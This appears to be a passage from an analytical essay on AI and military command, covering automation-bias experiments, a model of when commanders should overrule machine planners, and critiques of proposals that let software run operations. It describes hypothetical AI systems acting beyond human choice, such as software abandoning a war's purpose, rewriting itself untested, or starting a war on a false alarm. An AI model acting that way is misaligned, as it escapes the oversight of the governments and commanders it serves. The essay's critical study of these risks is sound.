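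The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Reimagining Command and Control* (2024) calls command the essential human task in war, includes the design of operations in that task, and treats machines as a way for people to extend their abilities. A narrower reading of the task would leave the design to software, while the commander would set the purpose and the acceptable risk and make the final choice. Some of the vocabulary is already changing. Parameters' *From the Editor in Chief* (2026) introduces a commentary on "AI-enabled mission command". The commentary argues that armed forces should worry less about a model's reliability alone and more about how well it fits the people who work with it.

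This reading has much in its favour. Clausewitz thought that war serves policy, so choosing the purpose is the most important decision. Prussian commanders kept that decision while their general staff worked out most of the rest. A commander who no longer had to supervise the drafting of tables would also have more time to visit subordinates and explain the purpose to them.

The strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith draws a distinction between intelligence and judgment that seems to support it. In *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), he defines intelligence as the capacity to acquire, organize and reason from information. Armies once needed experts, institutions and a lot of time to do this. Smith argues that judgment becomes more important now that AI can supply analysis and alternative plans quickly.

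But Smith leaves open whether AI can only assist judgment or may eventually exercise it. He defines strategy as calculating how means relate to political ends against an opponent and under uncertainty, and he points out that this definition doesn't require a person to do the calculating. His position is reasonable, and it means that his distinction can't permanently separate human work from machine work. As with tacit knowledge, defining judgment as human would not show that people choose better than machines.

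A more practical difficulty is that commanders often discover the right purpose while working on the plan. Sookermany and Slensvik, who teach planning at the Norwegian staff college, report in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that their students tend to follow the standard procedure and settle quickly on similar plans. When instructors make them ask what keeps the enemy fighting, or how its leaders see risk, the students often change their minds about what the operation has to achieve. A commander who states a purpose and leaves all the analysis to software may never reconsider that purpose.

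The two instructors also expect AI to strengthen whichever style of planning its designers had in mind. Current systems are best suited to the Anglo-American habit of breaking an enemy down into parts and looking for the vital one. In an older German tradition, commanders look for an opportunity as the battle develops, and in a Soviet one they try to keep steady pressure on the whole enemy system. A planner built for the first style could answer every question correctly and still keep the staff from seeing the battle differently. Designers could reduce the problem by having the software generate an argument from each tradition, which a language model can do easily, but a hurried staff might not read all three.

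Johnson adds that predictions and judgments are hard to keep apart. In the river-crossing example, the brigade can try to get its vehicles over the river or to draw the enemy's reserve towards it. If the software gives the first a 70 per cent chance of success and the second 20 per cent, most commanders will choose the first. The commander still formally chooses the purpose, but the forecast makes the second option look foolish. A service that adopts the narrower reading would have to train commanders to question forecasts, including how the software arrived at the 20 per cent.

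### When approval becomes routine

There is a sensible case for approving much of a machine's work without close review. Generals don't recalculate the fuel tables their staffs give them. If a planner is usually right, checking everything wastes time, and changing its plans may make them worse. The habit becomes a problem when it spreads to decisions that the manuals still reserve for the commander's judgment.

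Readers could not tell from the text of doctrine how much planning had passed to software. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an Australian article, holds that AI may disrupt parts of the character of war but leaves its nature as a human endeavour unchanged. A military service could repeat that claim whether software drafted one annex or every order.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat think the change is already under way. They describe three connected problems: automation bias, less variety in thinking when everyone uses similar models, and political choices hidden in the design of software. They call the last of these "delegated infopolitik". An example would be an engineer who sets how many civilian deaths the planning software treats as equal to a day's delay, without any commander or minister seeing the number. Their main concern is that relying on a machine weakens the skill needed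 to supervise it, because officers learn judgment by exercising it.

As evidence, they state that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong. Experiments give a much wider range. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a result near the bottom of their range. In its first experiment, 135 participants saw eight images flash by, each with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian ally. One image then returned without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent.

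That is alarming, but the robot's advice was unreliable rather than demonstrably wrong. Participants couldn't look at the symbol again, and nobody told them whether they had been right. They also kept some ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. If they had reversed 58.3 per cent of right and wrong answers alike, their accuracy would have been lower, at about 46 per cent.

People who can check the advice follow it much less often when it is wrong. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. In the easier trials, where all the features were visible, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0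 per cent, including trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

The cadets' training may explain their advantage, but they also took the test three years after the public did and knew more about AI. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The 236 cadets each did five easier trials and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which makes about 519 trials with advice. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included trials in which cadets already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

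Experience helps less when the evidence is hard to read. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes a study in which wrong suggestions from a supposed AI cut radiologists' accuracy on mammograms from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. Experienced radiologists lost less. In another study, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and chose worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. The range of 60 to 80 per cent is therefore not a general rate of automation bias. The rate depends largely on whether people can check the answer and still bother to. Commanders guessing what the enemy will do next are closer to Holbrook's participants.

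People do resist some advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none reported following it blindly. This is weak reassurance, because few people would describe themselves as following anything blindly. Even the Army War College player who defended a flawed plan gave a reason, which was that the machine had approved it.

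These short experiments can't show whether reliance erodes skill over years. The Australian National University's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) warns that automation bias can make leaders less likely to maintain their own expertise. An article on The Cove warns of the loss of "productive struggle", the hard thinking that forms an officer's judgment. Both concerns are plausible given what Kahneman and Klein found about practice and feedback, but nobody appears to have measured the effect in a military staff.

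Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that commanders write down their reasoning for later audit, that colleagues formally challenge it, and that headquarters remain able to work without the software. Written reasons would be particularly useful if officers had to record them before they knew the outcome, because the officers would then get feedback that experience often doesn't provide. The obvious risk is that busy officers will ask a language model to write their reasons.

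A commander's approval may also come too late to matter. War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap", in which software removes options before the commander sees any. This differs from automation bias because a commander can weigh the visible options perfectly and still never see the best one. In one scenario, aircraft are short of fuel when an AI highlights a single building, and that building becomes the only option considered. Mission command doctrine covers who may decide, but it depends on that person being able to see the alternatives.

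Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza may be a real example of decisions moving to an earlier stage. Early reports said that officers had only seconds to approve the people whom a system called Lavender had identified. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the most important human judgment was the choice of that level, and timing the approvals would have taught researchers little about human control.

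### When a commander should overrule the machine

Suppose a commander and a machine planner each choose between the same two plans. The machine picks the better plan 80 per cent of the time and the commander 65 per cent, and their errors are independent. Only the machine is right in 0.80 × 0.35, or 28 per cent, of cases, and only the commander is right in 0.20 × 0.65, or 13 per cent. They therefore disagree in 41 per cent of cases, and the machine is right in 68 per cent of those.

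A commander who always follows the machine succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Because there are only two plans, every override either corrects a mistake or creates one. If the commander overrides the machine in a fraction *f* of their disagreements, and is right in a fraction *r* of those overrides, the overall success rate is

0.80 + 0.41*f*(2*r* − 1).

This exceeds 80 per cent only when *r* is above one half. A commander who overrides every time is right in only 32 per cent of those overrides and falls back to 65 per cent overall.

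To override the machine well, a commander therefore needs a reason to think that this case is different. The commander may know, for example, that the engineers always finish their bridges late. Suppose doubts based on such knowledge arise in 40 per cent of the disagreements where the machine is wrong, but in only 10 per cent of those where it is right. Acting on them corrects 5.2 decisions in every hundred and spoils 2.8, so the success rate rises to 82.4 per cent. The commander may feel just as confident about a vaguer unease, but if it arises in 40 per cent of the disagreements where the machine is wrong and 30 per cent of those where it is right, acting on it corrects 5.2 decisions and spoils 8.4, and the success rate falls to 76.8 per cent.

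Shared errors and enemy deception change the calculation. The first two rows of the table keep the accuracy rates of 80 and 65 per cent. In the second row, the commander and the machine are both wrong in 15 per cent of cases instead of 7, perhaps because they learned from the same manuals and read the same reports. In the third row, the enemy fools the machine, which is right only 40 per cent of the time. In the last row, false reports reduce the accuracy of both to 40 per cent, and both are wrong in 55 per cent of cases.

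| Case | They disagree | Machine right when they disagree | Right when they agree | Most that overriding could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 41% | 68% | 88% | 13 points |
| Shared errors | 25% | 80% | 80% | 5 points |
| Enemy deceives the machine | 53% | 26% | 55% | 39 points |
| Enemy deceives both | 10% | 50% | 39% | 5 points |

A plan that both the staff and the machine choose is right 88 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80 per cent of the time, the same as the machine alone, if they share errors at this level. A staff that reads the machine's plan before drafting its own will probably share more of its errors, which is a good argument for withholding the machine's plan until the staff has drafted one.

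A commander can contribute most when the enemy is deceiving the machine. The Dignified Rant's *Artificial Intelligence is Not a Silver Bullet* (2025), a commentator's blog post, quotes an account of Chinese troops learning to disguise vehicles from sensors and feed false data to an enemy's AI. The account is second-hand, but the tactic is an obvious one to try. A commander who visits the front or telephones a battalion may still have a source of information that the enemy hasn't corrupted. If so, the commander would be right in nearly three-quarters of the disagreements with the machine.

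It is hard to know when to override the machine. A commander who can't tell which battles involve deception, and so overrides it every time, does better than by following it only if the enemy fools the machine in more than 37.5 per cent of battles. If the commander's map shows the same false reports that the machine reads, the commander's second opinion adds very little.

Research outside the armed forces suggests that people often override machines badly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together helped when the person was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. This seems to be the review that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite for their claim that the benefits vanish once people stop checking,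 but the difference it found depended on who performed better.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with AI agents reading the studies. People with AI beat people alone by about half a standard deviation, but fell about a third of a standard deviation short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results were better when the two handled different parts of a task, though this is only an association, and few of the experiments tested the AI alone. Still, the pattern suggests that a commander may add more by supplying facts and setting limits than by choosing between finished plans.

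Wrongly overriding a machine can cause many deaths. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A doctrine that told commanders to trust their own judgment over the machine's would not have saved the passengers.

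### The case for a new text

Some officers and scholars want to change the doctrine openly. In a discussion introduced by War Room (2026), Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras argue that human intuition is not indispensable, though people may wish it were. Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, call for a "paradigm shift in military doctrine". They want groups of AI agents to take an active part in designing operations and to revise them as the battle changes, instead of following a fixed sequence of steps. They warn that human-centred decisions may hold back a force that keeps its old procedures.

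An honest text could state which decisions software may make, who sets the software's limits and when a person must step in. Officers would then know what they had to answer for, and trainers would know what to teach. But in their version, Liikola and Blomvall suggest that objectives need no longer be fixed and can emerge from continuous work between people and agents. This is a weakness because a commander who lets the objective change has no fixed standard for judging the plan, and a government may find its forces pursuing something it never chose.

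James Lacey goes furthest, rejecting the promise in Ground Combat Element 2040 that technology will never replace human judgment. In Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), he extends his forecast that forces insisting on human control will lose to those whose people only supervise the software and step in when needed. He reasons that a pause for human approval stops only one side. If two machine-run forces each make 100 decisions a second, a five-second pause by one lets the other make 500 decisions unanswered.

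Lacey describes a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets. It loses 1,000 drones at the first target, so software reassigns some of the rest. Higher-level programs can send more drones from another region or abandon an operation. All of these programs follow the commander's intent, which people and AI write together before the war, after testing it in thousands of simulations. The commander gives the system no other order once the fighting starts.

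For this reason, Lacey thinks officers will have to understand war more deeply than any earlier staff. In his view, they will have no chance to learn during the battle, and must write into the intent every moral limit that armies once trusted commanders to observe. He concedes that the machines may fail when they meet something outside their training, and that both sides may run out of drones before either wins, in which case soldiers would have to take and hold ground. He also wants the decision to start a war to stay with people.

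Even in fast fights between swarms, where Lacey's forecast is strongest, the length of the order is a problem. He expects it to run to tens of thousands of pages, compared with the Army's three to five sentences. At two minutes a page, a commander would need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, to read 30,000 pages, and by then the document would have changed. The commander would have to sign most of it unread. Lacey's plan to move human judgment to the start of the war could therefore lead to the same routine approval that others fear during the war.

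Some of the choices Lacey gives to software are also political. He suggests that programs might break off operations in the Taiwan Strait and look for better opportunities elsewhere. For a government that had gone to war to defend Taiwan, this would mean abandoning the purpose of the war. The order could forbid it, but only if its writers had thought of it. Lacey also expects the software to rewrite itself as it fights, so later versions would be running untested even if officers had tested how the first one interpreted the order.

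Lacey wants only people to be able to start a war, but he also wants forces to be ready to defend themselves without human permission if an enemy attacks, so a false alarm could start a war. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly decided that a computer's warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on. Keating argues that having a person in the loop doesn't remove the risks, and the case of the Vincennes crew shows why, but under Lacey's rule there might be no person to question the warning.

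Whether officers can develop the deeper expertise Lacey demands also depends on how they learn. Woessner (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence in Professional Military Education*, wants military colleges to keep AI from replacing students' own reading, writing and critical thinking. Lacey had replied to an earlier version of this view that such colleges are not "grade school" and that their students can already read and write. That is true, but writing an order that has to foresee an entire war takes much more than literacy. If officers learn to plan mainly by approving a machine's plans, they may lack the knowledge that Lacey's doctrine would require.

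Procedure would not delay new doctrine for long. Mattis needed only a memorandum to end his command's support for effects-based operations. It is harder to persuade a service that its account of command is wrong before a war has proved it, and Prussia changed only after its defeat at Jena. A service that wants to change before a war forces it to could begin with air defence against drone swarms, where people already have the least time to decide, and write down exactly what the software may do there.
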